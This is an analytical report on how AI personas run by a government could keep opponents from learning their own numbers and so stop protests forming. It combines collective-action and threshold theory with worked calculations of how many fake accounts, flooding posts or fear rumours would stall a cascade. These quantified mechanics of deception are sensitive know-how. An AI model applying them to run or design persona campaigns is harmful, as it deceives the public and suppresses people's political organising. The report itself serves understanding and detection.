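# Could AI personas let regimes suppress collective action before it forms?

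## Why people who oppose a regime often stay silent

Collective action is many people acting together for a shared aim, such as a protest or a strike, where each person's safety and success depend on how many others join. It often fails to happen even where a government has many opponents. Economists and political scientists have studied that failure since the 1960s, mostly as a problem of incentives (what a person stands to lose) and information (what that person can find out about everyone else). Language models, the AI systems that write fluent text, are relevant to the information problem. An incumbent, meaning the government or ruler in power, elected or not, can use them to run online identities that pass for ordinary citizens. Enough of these might keep the incumbent's opponents from learning how many they are, so that a protest never starts.

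Suppose Marta, a pharmacist in a city of half a million people, thinks the government is corrupt and would vote it out in an honest election. She has told only her husband. On a Wednesday she sees a post calling people to the central square on Saturday at six. Dozens of people who appear to be locals have replied, including a bus driver who thinks foreigners pay the organisers, a mother grateful for the new clinic, and a student who is sure none of his friends will go. The rest of her feed is much the same. She has three days to decide whether to go, and no way to find out what most people in the city think.

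### Free riding and safety in numbers

Even if protesting took only a free evening, Marta would have a reason to stay at home. If the incumbent falls, she gets the better government whether or not she protests. If she goes, she gives up her evening, and one more person among thousands hardly changes the outcome. Economists call this free riding. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their shared interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part, even if they all agree on the aim and the methods. He made an exception for small groups, where some people may well act voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group.

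Gordon Tullock, another economist, applied the argument to revolutions in 1971 and found that it implied they should not happen. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024), a review of fifty years of work on the puzzle, describes this as a paradox because the reasoning is correct but the conclusion is absurd, since vast numbers of people have taken part in revolutions. The review finds none of the proposed solutions entirely satisfactory. One solution, worked out in Mehdi Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles*, is that people care a little about each other. In his model, a citizen joins a protest if what she stands to lose by going is less than (b₀ + b₁N)/(N + 1). Here N is the number of other citizens, b₀ is the value she puts on her own gain from success, and b₁ is the value she puts on each other person's gain. As the population grows, the chance that her presence decides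 the outcome shrinks, but the total good at stake grows. For a large N the expression is close to b₁, which is small but not zero. So some people will go, and Marta may be one of them if she has little enough to lose.

Joining a protest may be risky because the police will be there, but the risk to each person falls as the crowd grows. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that can punish only a limited number of protesters, chosen at random. If the police can detain 200 people, each protester's chance of arrest is 80 percent in a crowd of 250 and 1 percent in a crowd of 20,000. Someone who will accept at most a 2 percent chance needs a crowd of at least 10,000. Jehiel and Leduc call this size the dissuasion threshold, above which punishment no longer deters people.

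Opponents compare the crowd size at which they expect the government to strike with the size at which a movement would be worth joining if nobody were punished. Suppose everyone like Marta expects the government to strike at 10,000 people but thinks a crowd under 15,000 would achieve nothing. In the model, nobody then joins, because they all expect the government to strike before the crowd is big enough to be useful.

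News that others are going to a protest can therefore keep free riders at home, since the rest will manage without them, while encouraging people who fear arrest to go. Shadmehr shows that even without the risk of arrest, the effect of such news depends on how many people the protest needs. Citizens in his model weigh their chance of being decisive. In an example with eleven citizens, if three protesters are enough, Marta is decisive only when exactly two of the other ten go. If she expects each of them to go with a probability of 20 percent, her chance of being decisive is about 30 percent. If she raises her estimate to 50 percent, that chance falls to about 4 percent, so she has less reason to go. If success takes nine protesters, she is decisive only when exactly eight others go, and the same change in her estimate raises her chance from under one in ten thousand to about 4 percent, which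 gives her more reason to go.

Shadmehr concludes that free riding, where people stay home because they expect others to protest, dominates when a movement has modest aims, such as voicing anger about corruption. When the movement aims to topple the regime, coordination dominates, and people are more willing to join if they expect others to. A government that makes protesters look scarce would therefore probably keep people at home when its survival is at stake, but might draw a few more to a modest march. In his model, though, protesting is no safer in a larger crowd. Adding the safety in numbers that Jehiel and Leduc describe would make people more encouraged by the presence of others in both cases.

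### What people want and what they show

All of this depends on Marta's estimate of what other people will do, and she has poor evidence for it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they convey to others. He calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure makes the two differ, as it does whenever Marta nods along at work.

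In Kuran's account, an opponent of the regime deciding whether to speak up weighs her reputation against her integrity. People reward and punish each other for the side they take, and the rewards for joining a camp grow with its size. Integrity matters because pretending is uncomfortable. Kuran leaves out the value of a better government because, he argues, one person has a negligible influence on it and knows this. Her choice therefore depends heavily on how strong she expects the opposition to be. If she thinks it is tiny, the harm to her reputation from speaking up outweighs the gain in self-respect, so she keeps quiet or even likes a pro-government post. A neighbour who feels exactly as she does sees this and counts one more supporter of the regime.

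A majority can oppose a regime in silence without knowing that it is a majority. A person's threshold is the share of others she must believe are taking part in collective action before she joins, and threshold models explain how this silence can break suddenly. The obvious way for a government to keep people silent is to influence their beliefs about how many others are taking part.

### Bots, commentators and personas

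Governments have used human writers to influence such beliefs for years, and China's is the best-known example. Organised commentary means posts written at a government's direction and presented as the views of ordinary people, whether people or software write them. We consider three kinds of author.

Simple bots post by following a script. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts these older, rule-based bots with newer ones that use language models to write personal, human-sounding posts in context. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that the early bots were often easy to catch because they had thin profiles, repeated the same messages and were active in obvious patterns. Paid commentators are people who write to order, usually under invented names. They can hold a real argument, but they work limited hours and type at human speed.

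An AI persona is an online identity presented as a real person whose words and actions an AI system produces. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied tones, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, contrasts older botnets, which broadcast slogans, with swarms, which could answer critics and build up credibility over time. A persona could argue with Marta about the clinic, remember in June what she wrote in March, and do the same with thousands of other people in the same hour.

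Real operations do not keep to these types. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) sorts online influence by whether the account belongs to a real person and whether a machine writes the words. Splitting its automated accounts into scripted bots and AI personas gives five cases.

| Who posts | Identity on the account | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bot | Invented | A script |
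| Paid commentator | Usually invented | A person, to order |
| AI persona | Invented | An AI system |
| Citizen posting supplied text | Real | An AI system |
| Independent citizen | Real | That citizen |

Kunst and colleagues focus on the fourth row, which they call "cyborg propaganda". A central office sends out an instruction, software turns it into thousands of differently worded posts, each in the style of the person who will publish it, and those people post them on their own accounts. The people are real, but they hide the fact that one office is behind what look like independent opinions. When a government runs the office, this is organised commentary, but the accounts are not personas. This might well be the more effective form for Marta, since the praise could come from her cousin.

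"AI persona" is best understood as one end of a scale of automation. *On Capturing the Narrative* describes many campaigns in which AI produces material in bulk and human operators select, edit and place it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* expects mixed teams of people and machines to be more common than fully autonomous ones, because an effective operation still depends on people with local connections.

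### Three ways to stop a protest

A regime that wants to prevent a protest can punish people who attend and warn them beforehand that it will. It can hide the call to protest by deleting the post or blocking the site. Or it can keep people from learning that others would join. It can then leave the post up, as long as those who see it have no reason to think anyone will respond.

People notice punishment and censorship, which is a drawback for the government. Jehiel and Leduc treat repression as a step that a government may be able to take only once, with uncertain success, and so is tempted to delay. Their example is the Mubarak government in Egypt, which hesitated in early 2011 when many observers expected decisive measures against the growing crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square.

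Visible censorship can backfire, as the political scientist Margaret Roberts explained in an interview with Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. People who notice it conclude that the government has something to hide, and some go looking for it. When China blocked Instagram, many users learned to get around the country's internet controls for the first time. Roberts distinguishes censorship by fear, which relies on punishment, from "friction", which makes material slower or harder to reach, and "flooding", which buries it under distracting posts.

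Flooding is hard to class as either hiding information or keeping opponents from learning about each other. Roberts reasonably calls it censorship, since it keeps people from reading something. But nobody has to remove anything, and what gets buried under other material may be the sign Marta needs that other people are willing to act. Fake citizens are well suited to flooding, so this report treats it as a way to keep opponents from learning about each other.

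An incumbent may not gain from such ignorance. Jehiel and Leduc also examine the case in which people cannot see how large a protest has become. To keep the size hidden, the government may then wait longer before using force, and meanwhile the crowd can grow too large for punishment to deter anyone. They suggest that a government may sometimes do better to publish the numbers. Their case concerns a movement already under way, whereas Marta is deciding before there is a crowd to count, but an incumbent may still lose a deterrent by keeping its opponents ignorant.

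### What fake citizens could change, and how one would know

Fake citizens could act on Marta's decision at three points:

- **How many people seem to support the regime.** If the bus driver, the mother and the student are all personas, she has overestimated the incumbent's support by three, and by far more over a year of reading. Schroeder and colleagues call this false impression of many independent people agreeing a "synthetic consensus".
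- **Whether she sees a real call to act.** Enough chatter can push the post about Saturday out of her feed, or leave it there with the replies from people who mean to go somewhere below the two hundredth comment.
- **Whether she trusts the people she meets online.** Once she suspects that many accounts are fake, a stranger who writes "I'll be there" is worth less to her, even when the stranger is real. Schroeder and colleagues expect such distrust to drive some people into closed groups and others into silence.

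Only the last of these works on a citizen who has seen through the operation. It could also hurt the incumbent, because that citizen may stop believing the praise.

To show that AI personas suppress protest, a researcher would need evidence of three things. First, wavering opponents would have to see the material, since it does not help the regime much if its readers are already loyal. Second, the material would have to lower their estimate of how many others would protest. Improving their opinion of the government would be ordinary persuasion, which is a separate effect. Third, the lower estimate would have to keep some of them at home. The best evidence would come from people whose exposure differed by chance, with a record of how many others they expected to protest and whether they protested themselves.

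AI personas might fail to suppress protest. People might discount online praise of the regime and keep their existing estimates of how many others oppose it, or they might base those estimates on friends, workmates and what they see in the street. If the estimates did fall, turnout might still hold steady or even rise, as Shadmehr's reasoning allows when the protest's aims are modest.

The number of posts is very weak evidence because exposure can be very uneven. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content that Russia's Internet Research Agency put on Twitter during its 2016 operation. Bot counts are also weak evidence because they can miss the people who take part. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), a study of the suppression of the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Persian-language Twitter, starts from the possibility that ordinary citizens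 and politicians took part in the suppression too. It therefore estimates how likely an account is to belong to an inauthentic coordinated campaign, instead of the usual estimate of how likely it is to be a bot.

Governments have most reason to post when they expect unrest, so heavy posting alongside large protests would not prove that the posting failed. If no protest takes place, the posting may have worked, but people may equally have been afraid or content. Surveys may not settle which explanation is right, because people who hide their views from colleagues may also hide them from pollsters, a problem Kuran described.

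## How hidden opposition turns into sudden protest

Two equally angry cities can have protests of very different sizes, with 100,000 people in one and a few dozen in the other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His model covers any choice between two actions whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others choose the same way, such as going on strike, walking out of a dull lecture or, his main example, joining a riot. Each person has a threshold, the share of the crowd that must join before they do. An "instigator", with a threshold of zero, riots even if nobody else does. A cautious person might wait until 80 percent of the crowd has joined, and someone with a threshold of 100 percent never joins. Granovetter takes these thresholds as given and works out what the crowd will do.

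### One person's threshold

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and those two are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 2. This process, called a cascade, continues until all 100 are rioting.

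If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator breaks a window, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a deranged troublemaker among them.

He gives a rule for working out where any crowd stops. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

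r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 percent of the crowd has joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or lower will have joined by the next step, and nobody else will. The process stops at a fixed point, a share r for which F(r), the share of people with a threshold of r or lower, equals r. In the crowd that produced a single rioter, 1 percent is a fixed point because one person has joined and only that person has a threshold of 1 percent or lower. That crowd has another fixed point at 100 percent. If anyone joined the instigator, the people with a threshold of 2 percent would follow, and the rest would join in turn.

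Thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 99 are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average threshold of 25 percent, varying only its spread, or standard deviation. As the standard deviation grows to about 12.2 points, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six in a hundred. Past that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

Applying the rule step by step shows where the jump comes from. With a spread of 12 points, about 1.9 percent of people will act alone. Once they have joined, 2.7 percent are willing, then just over 3 percent, and turnout settles at about 4 percent. With a spread of 12.5, turnout starts at 2.3 percent and rises to 3.5, 4.2 and then 4.8. The increases shrink to less than half a point, then grow again because turnout is climbing into the part of the bell curve where most people's thresholds lie, and nearly everyone ends up protesting.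 With a spread of 12, almost everyone would also join if some outside event pushed turnout past the tipping point of about 9 percent.

If people's willingness to protest varies more widely around the same average, more people will act early and just as many more will hold out until almost everyone has joined. A government that tracked the average would see no warning.

Chance can also decide whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city has the even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather from it at random. In 37 percent of gatherings, there is no instigator, so nobody riots. In another 14 percent, there is one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join in. So more than half the time, a population capable of a riot produces at most one rioter. Macy and Evtushenko reworked the model in 2020 and likewise found that small chance differences between groups stall cascades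 at unpredictable levels. One peaceful gathering is therefore poor evidence about whether the next will be peaceful.

### Why revolutions surprise the people who lead them

Granovetter's rioters can see each other. Opponents of a regime mostly cannot, and Kuran derives their thresholds from the trade-off between reputation and integrity that keeps them hidden. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly a citizen privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of society that she expects to side with it openly. If she backs the government in public, she gets G(1 − S), the social rewards of belonging to its camp, plus N(1 − x), the comfort of being honest, which is small if she dislikes the government. If she backs the opposition, she gets H(S) + N(x). She speaks up when

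H(S) + N(x) > G(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Because a camp's rewards grow with its size, a rise in S raises the left side and lowers the right. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal. It falls if she comes to dislike the regime more. It also falls if the regime punishes its critics less, even if her opinion of it hasn't changed.

Two years later, in *Now out of Never*, an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran illustrated the argument with ten people. Their thresholds, in percent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person at 0 always opposes the regime openly, which puts the opposition at 10 percent, too low for anyone else to join. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins, raising the opposition to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join,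 which brings in the fourth, and so on until the opposition reaches 90 percent and only the last person is still loyal. If the third person's threshold had been 30, the same encounter would have raised the opposition only from 10 percent to 20.

Kuran's earlier article compares two countries where everybody backs the government in public. In the first, open opposition grows to 80 percent if people expect it to exceed 50 percent, and otherwise collapses. In the second, it becomes unanimous if people expect it to be just above 20 percent. Kuran defines a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible swing minus the jump in expectations needed to start it, which gives 0.3 for the first country and 0.8 for the second. Before the jump, open opposition is zero in both, so neither the government nor its opponents can tell which kind of country they live in.

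Expectations cannot always start a revolution. Where most people are fairly content, or where the rewards for loyalty are large enough, the status quo is the only self-sustaining outcome, and rumours about the opposition's strength cannot change it for long. Discontent may not be enough either. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population opposes the regime as strongly as his scale allows, yet all of them support it in public.

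This would explain why even people with a great deal at stake have misjudged revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA found Iran to be an island of stability, and the Shah fled 16 months later. Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, predicted that his generation would not live to see the revolution. Soon afterwards, people queuing for food in Petrograd mixed in the streets with locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women leaving their factories to mark Women's Day. The crowd brought down the monarchy within four days.

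Leaders matter in Kuran's account because they are unusually good at sensing and exposing hidden discontent, even if they do not know exactly how widespread it is. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince Iranians that an overwhelming majority opposed the Shah, which raised S directly. He also courted the army, because a soldier who changes sides counts for more than a civilian who does. The Shah made Khomeini's job easier by giving the press more freedom, opening some military trials to the public and wavering over using force, each of which made opposition look less dangerous.

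### Knowing that others know

People in these models respond to an estimate of how many others have joined. The game theorist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people who must act together also need common knowledge. Each person must know that the others are willing, that they know she is willing, that they know she knows they are, and so on. Chwe thinks creating this knowledge is a large part of what public rituals are for. A spectator at a coronation may learn nothing new about the king, but she sees that everyone around her is watching the same thing and can see her watching.

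In one of Chwe's examples, each of four people will revolt if at least three of them do. They know only whether their own contacts are willing. Call them Ana, Ben, Carlo and Dita, and place them in a square, so that Ana is in contact with Ben and Dita but not with Carlo. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dita are willing, which makes three. But she doesn't know whether Carlo is loyal to the regime. If he is, Ben, who has no contact with Dita, can't be sure that three people will revolt, so he will stay at home. Ana therefore can't rely on Ben, and she stays at home too. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody revolts even though all four are willing.

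Now suppose the group has the same number of contacts, arranged differently. Ana, Ben and Carlo all know each other, and Dita knows only Carlo. Ana, Ben and Carlo revolt, because each knows that the other two are willing and that those two know this about each other. The group as a whole has no more information than before, but three of its members now share it.

A message sent privately to every citizen can therefore achieve less than a public one. If 10,000 people each get an anonymous text saying that the other 9,999 oppose the government, none of them can tell whether anyone else got it or believed it. In a crowd, they can see each other. Marta is worse off than Ana because only her husband knows what she thinks.

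### Leipzig, 1989

Leipzig, then East Germany's second-largest city, is a good place to test these ideas because people protested there every week. They had been meeting on Mondays for peace prayers at St Nicholas Church since the early 1980s, and in September 1989 marches began to follow the prayers. Rough estimates put the crowd at several thousand people on 25 September, perhaps 20,000 on 2 October, about 70,000 on 9 October, more than 100,000 a week later and several hundred thousand by early November. The city had about half a million inhabitants, though some marchers came from elsewhere. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

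On 9 October the authorities massed police, soldiers and militia in Leipzig, and many people expected them to shoot, but they did not. Two activists filmed the march from a church tower, and the next day West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed the footage. These events fit Chwe's argument well. Nobody had to call a protest for the following Monday, because people in Leipzig knew the day and the place and knew that everyone else there did too. After the broadcast, they also knew that people across the country had seen the crowd.

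In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Susanne Lohmann studied 42 of the Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as a cascade of information that publicly revealed how bad the regime was, after which it could not survive. In Kuran's account, citizens already know what they think of the government, and they learn from a large crowd that it has become safer to say so. In Lohmann's, citizens are unsure how bad the government is, because each has only limited experience of it. A clerk who has been refused a travel permit may put it down to bad luck. When tens of thousands of people take a risk to complain, he learns that his experience was typical and thinks worse of the government.

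What people can learn from a crowd depends on what they expected. In Lohmann's account, a march of 50,000 may hurt the movement if everyone expected 100,000, whereas in Granovetter's model only the number present counts. It also matters who marches. Committed dissidents would have come anyway, so people learn more from seeing a neighbour who has never complained about anything.

The rise in turnout that autumn fits both accounts, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Some of it may need neither explanation, since marching was plainly less dangerous after the state held its fire on 9 October. The later decline probably favours Lohmann, but only slightly. Lohmann argues that the demonstrations faded as they stopped telling people anything new. In Kuran's model, an opposition that has passed its tipping point should stay large, so the decline seems to count against him. But his S is the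 share of people who openly side with the opposition, and they had little reason to keep marching once they could do that at work, in the newspapers and, in March 1990, in a free election.

Some historians doubt that crowds brought down the East European regimes. *Uncivil Society*, by Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, attributes 1989 to the implosion of the communist establishment and dismisses the focus on the opposition, except in Poland, as fiction. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books admired much of the book's history of why communism failed but thought this argument spoiled it. Kotkin also compared East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run. A bank run is a typical cascade, because each depositor withdraws for fear that the others will. His view may therefore be closer to Kuran's than it sounds, though an important difference is that the people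 who panicked were mostly officials. Kuran leaves room for this by giving influential people more weight in S.

### Thresholds are visible only afterwards

The Leipzig figures can be made to fit a threshold model, but so can any rising series of numbers. In a city of half a million, turnout rose from about 1 percent of the population to 4 percent, then 14 percent, then more than 20 percent. If each Monday is treated as one step of Granovetter's rule, about 4 percent of the city had thresholds of 1 percent or lower, about 14 percent had thresholds of 4 percent or lower, and so on. This fit explains nothing unless somebody could have known the thresholds in September.

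Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He describes a study by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 of the villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, and many were then nearly perfect. However, some of the characteristics he used could not have been measured before the period he was predicting. Thresholds for protest under a dictatorship are harder still to estimate, because the researchers in Korea had a date for nearly every decision about contraception, while people under a dictatorship hide their views from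 researchers too. In an essay on Kuran's ideas, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?"

Much of what Kuran knows about hidden discontent in Iran comes from accounts that people gave after the Shah was gone. He observes that it is prudent after a revolution to exaggerate one's part in it, and that many people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Some of the opposition that seems to have existed before the revolution may therefore have been invented afterward.

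Kuran's theory implies that revolutions will keep surprising people. That is a reasonable position, but it means that one more surprising revolution is not much of a test. Granovetter says his model would be useless if most people had thresholds of 0 or 100 percent, because hardly anyone's behaviour would then depend on anyone else's. He also assumes that the net benefit of joining turns positive only once as the crowd grows. Researchers can test this assumption by changing what people believe about turnout. One experiment before a march in Hong Kong found that some people became less likely to go when they learned that more others would.

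### Friends, strangers and organisations

In the simplest version of the model, everyone gives equal weight to everyone else's actions, which is not how people decide. Granovetter corrects this by counting friends more than strangers. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, someone with a threshold of 50 percent would stay out under the simple version. But if 20 people in the crowd are his friends, 15 of them have joined, and each friend counts double, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins.

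Granovetter's team also simulated these crowds with random friendships. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 riots in full if everyone is equally visible, but for most combinations of friendships and weights the team tried, the most common result was a single rioter. Results for the altered crowd, with its gap at 1, varied much less and rarely exceeded five to ten rioters. So a cascade that would happen if everyone were equally visible can fail when the people due to join next are paying most attention to others who haven't joined.

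*When do institutions suddenly collapse* simulates Kuran's model on a computer. Writing the theory as a program meant specifying parts that Kuran had left open, including each citizen's "zone of knowledge", the part of the system she can see. The paper's central question is how cascades depend on the zones of citizens who are more and less inclined to speak out. Kuran had instead assumed that everyone had the same estimate of the opposition's strength. He and Granovetter also mostly assumed that people took the numbers at face value, whereas later models include citizens who suspect that someone is manipulating those numbers.

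In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, the essayist Tom Slee (2012) argues more broadly that cascade and network models neglect organisations and institutions. Leipzig partly supports him. A church there had held regular meetings for years before the marches began, and its congregation included people who already trusted each other. Granovetter's rule would treat them as several hundred strangers with low thresholds. A pharmacist like Marta who belongs to such a group can find out what some of her fellow citizens think without relying on her feed, while one who has confided only in her husband has to judge by what strangers show her.

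## How fake supporters could stop a protest from growing

Marta judges the opposition's strength mostly by what strangers post, so an incumbent could try to keep her at home with fake accounts posing as strangers. Granovetter's rule gives a rough idea of how many accounts it would need. The numbers are only illustrative because the calculation has to assume people's thresholds. It also assumes that people take what they see at face value, so Marta counts every account as a citizen.

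### Diluting the crowd

Suppose that for every real citizen whose position Marta can see, she also sees b AI personas, all loyal to the regime. If a share r of real citizens is protesting, then only r out of every 1 + b apparent citizens are protesting, and turnout looks like r/(1 + b). With 100 real citizens, 20 of them protesting, and 100 personas, b is 1 and a turnout of 20 percent looks like 10 percent. People respond to the turnout they see, so the rule becomes

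r(t + 1) = F(r(t)/(1 + b))

and the protest stops growing when r = F(r/(1 + b)).

Suppose each person joins a protest once they see a certain share of others protesting, and these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points. Without personas, about 5 percent of people protest without waiting for anyone else. Once they do, 9 percent are willing to protest, then 14, 23, 46 and 92 percent, until nearly everyone has joined. The turning point is about 0.59 personas per citizen. Slightly below that, nearly everyone still ends up protesting, but slightly above it the protest stalls at about 15 percent.

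| Personas per real citizen (b) | Personas' share of visible voices | Where the protest settles | Turnout needed to restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Nearly everyone | Not needed |
| 0.5 | 33% | Nearly everyone | Not needed |
| 0.6 | 38% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 7% | Cannot restart |

With one persona per citizen, the protest restarts only if some outside event brings out about half the population at once. With half as many personas, the protest still succeeds, but it takes 20 steps to grow past half the city, compared with six when there are no personas. If each step took a day, the police would have two more weeks to find the organisers.

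In this model, personas multiply everyone's threshold by 1 + b. With b at 1, a person who was waiting for 30 percent of the city to join now waits for 60 percent, and a person who was waiting for 2 percent now waits for 4 percent. People who would protest alone still do. Dilution can therefore keep a protest from spreading but not from starting, so a government would need some other method to keep the square empty. In Marta's city of half a million, a protest that stalls at about 8 percent has about 41,000 people, twice the rough estimate for Leipzig on 2 October 1989.

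The last row of the table shows where the model becomes unrealistic. With more than about 1.14 personas per citizen, the rule implies that people would gradually go home even if the whole city were on the streets, because they would still be judging the turnout from their feeds. People in a crowd can look around, so dilution is plausible while people are deciding whether to go, but much less so once they are there.

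The calculation also assumes that everyone sees the same mixture of citizens and personas. If half the city sees ten personas per citizen and the other half sees none, the protest still grows to just over half the population. The unexposed half joins almost as if there were no personas, and its members bring in some of the others. A government would therefore do better to reach nearly everyone with a modest number of personas than to surround a few people with them. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter reached people very unevenly, which would be a serious weakness for this purpose.

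Ratios of bots to people as high as those in the table do occur. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied the core of the Twitter network that retweeted posts about the Black Lives Matter protests on 7 and 8 June 2020. They classified 50,982 accounts as probably automated and 27,221 as human, or nearly two bots for each person. Large protests still took place. This ratio is not b, though, because accounts that retweet a march's organisers make the protest look bigger. Only accounts that appear to be citizens who are staying at home or backing the other side make it look smaller.

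### Crowding out real calls

A government may also be able to keep Marta from finding the call to protest. Suppose 100,000 posts about her city appear in a day and 1,000 of them are real calls to go to the square on Saturday. If she reads 100 posts at random, her chance of seeing at least one call is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). If personas add 900,000 posts about football, the weather and the new clinic, only one post in a thousand is a call, and her chance falls to about 10 percent. If she reads 100 posts on each of the three days before the protest and the mixture stays the same, the added posts lower her chance from 95 percent to 26 percent.

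The effect on common knowledge is greater. If Marta and a friend read separately, the chance that both see a call to protest falls from 40 percent to just under 1 percent. Even if both see it, neither knows that the other has. The fake posts don't have to contain lies or mention politics.

Real feeds select posts rather than showing them at random. If a platform ranks posts by engagement (likes, replies and shares), a call to protest that thousands of people like can rise above 900,000 posts that nobody reads, and most of the government's effort is wasted. But personas can also like and reply to each other's posts. Schroeder and colleagues note that older influence campaigns already inflated engagement so that algorithms would show their material to more people. If Marta's feed shows her 100 posts a day, the personas have to fill those 100 places, and a few hundred well-liked posts might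 do that as well as 900,000 ignored ones.

Ranking can also work against the incumbent. Schroeder and colleagues expect that when AI-written posts fill the feeds, both algorithms and users may fall back on signs of trustworthiness such as follower numbers, verification badges and existing fame. That might help a famous dissident's call to protest, though it would bury one from a bus driver. If Marta's feed contains only people she has chosen to follow, the personas first have to persuade her to follow them, or persuade people she follows to share their posts.

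*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) simulates users who have limited attention and prefer higher-quality posts. Bots lowered the overall quality of what people saw mainly by reaching a critical fraction of the network, which mattered more than making their posts catchy. Targeting random users did more damage than targeting the best-connected ones. This fits the example of the half-exposed city, where reach also mattered more than intensity. In Keijzer and Mäs's model in *The strength of weak bots*, even bots that have little direct contact with people can spread falsehoods.

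At the peak of the Black Lives Matter protests, only about 12 percent of the online interactions that Li and colleagues counted were between two accounts they classed as human. Groups that had more contact with bots at the peak had lost more of their ties to each other by September, especially among the movement's supporters. Bots were not assigned to groups by chance, so something else about the heavily exposed groups may have caused the loss. The bots also didn't stop people from finding out about the protests.

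### Making protest look more dangerous

Marta might see the call, believe that thousands will answer it, and still stay at home because she is afraid. An account posing as a nurse could describe treating injuries after the last march, and another could warn that the police are photographing everyone who enters the square. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics until they withdraw from public life. People who see this learn that they could be harassed for speaking up too.

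Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model the choice between dissent and silence. Each person wants to express the dissent they feel and to avoid punishment, and "boldness" measures how much weight they give to the first. In one version, the authority gives the same punishment for every offence it notices above a tolerated level. Nobody then defies it unless their boldness exceeds

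severity/(1 − tolerance)

where tolerance runs from 0 (no dissent allowed) to 1 (any dissent allowed). If tolerance is 0.2 and severity is 1, a person needs a boldness above 1.25. If people come to think that the severity is 2, they need 2.5, even if the police have changed nothing. The model allows for this, because its results on individual behaviour still hold when people have only noisy estimates of the authority's policy.

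As an example, Daymude and colleagues cite the fall in traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after news broke in June 2013 of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Some people stopped reading these articles once they learned of the surveillance, which was already under way. But the news was true and came from major newspapers, so the fall in traffic is only indirect evidence of what rumours from unknown accounts can do.

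In the threshold model, fear has a much larger effect than dilution. If fear adds just over four points to everyone's threshold, raising the average from 25 to about 29 percent, the protest stalls at around 8 percent without any dilution. Matching that by dilution alone takes one persona for every citizen. Fear has a larger effect because it raises every threshold by the same amount, including the lowest, so fewer people act alone and fewer follow them at the start, when the protest is most fragile. The two effects also reinforce each other. If fear adds two points, the number of personas needed to stall the protest falls from 0.59 per citizen to 0.28.

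However, the rumours are unlikely to frighten everyone equally. The boldest people may ignore them, and some may become angry enough to go because of them. Frightening stories also reveal that other people are protesting, which the government would prefer to hide. If Marta reads that the police arrested 300 people last Saturday, she learns that at least 300 people went.

### The spiral of silence

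The best-known theory of how people fall silent when they think they are outnumbered is the spiral of silence, proposed by the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, attribute it to a fear of isolation. People sense what those around them think about a controversial subject and speak more readily if others seem to agree. Those who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of them. The view that remains may belong to a minority that was only louder. The theory is close to Kuran's preference falsification, except that here people mostly fear disapproval rather than the police.

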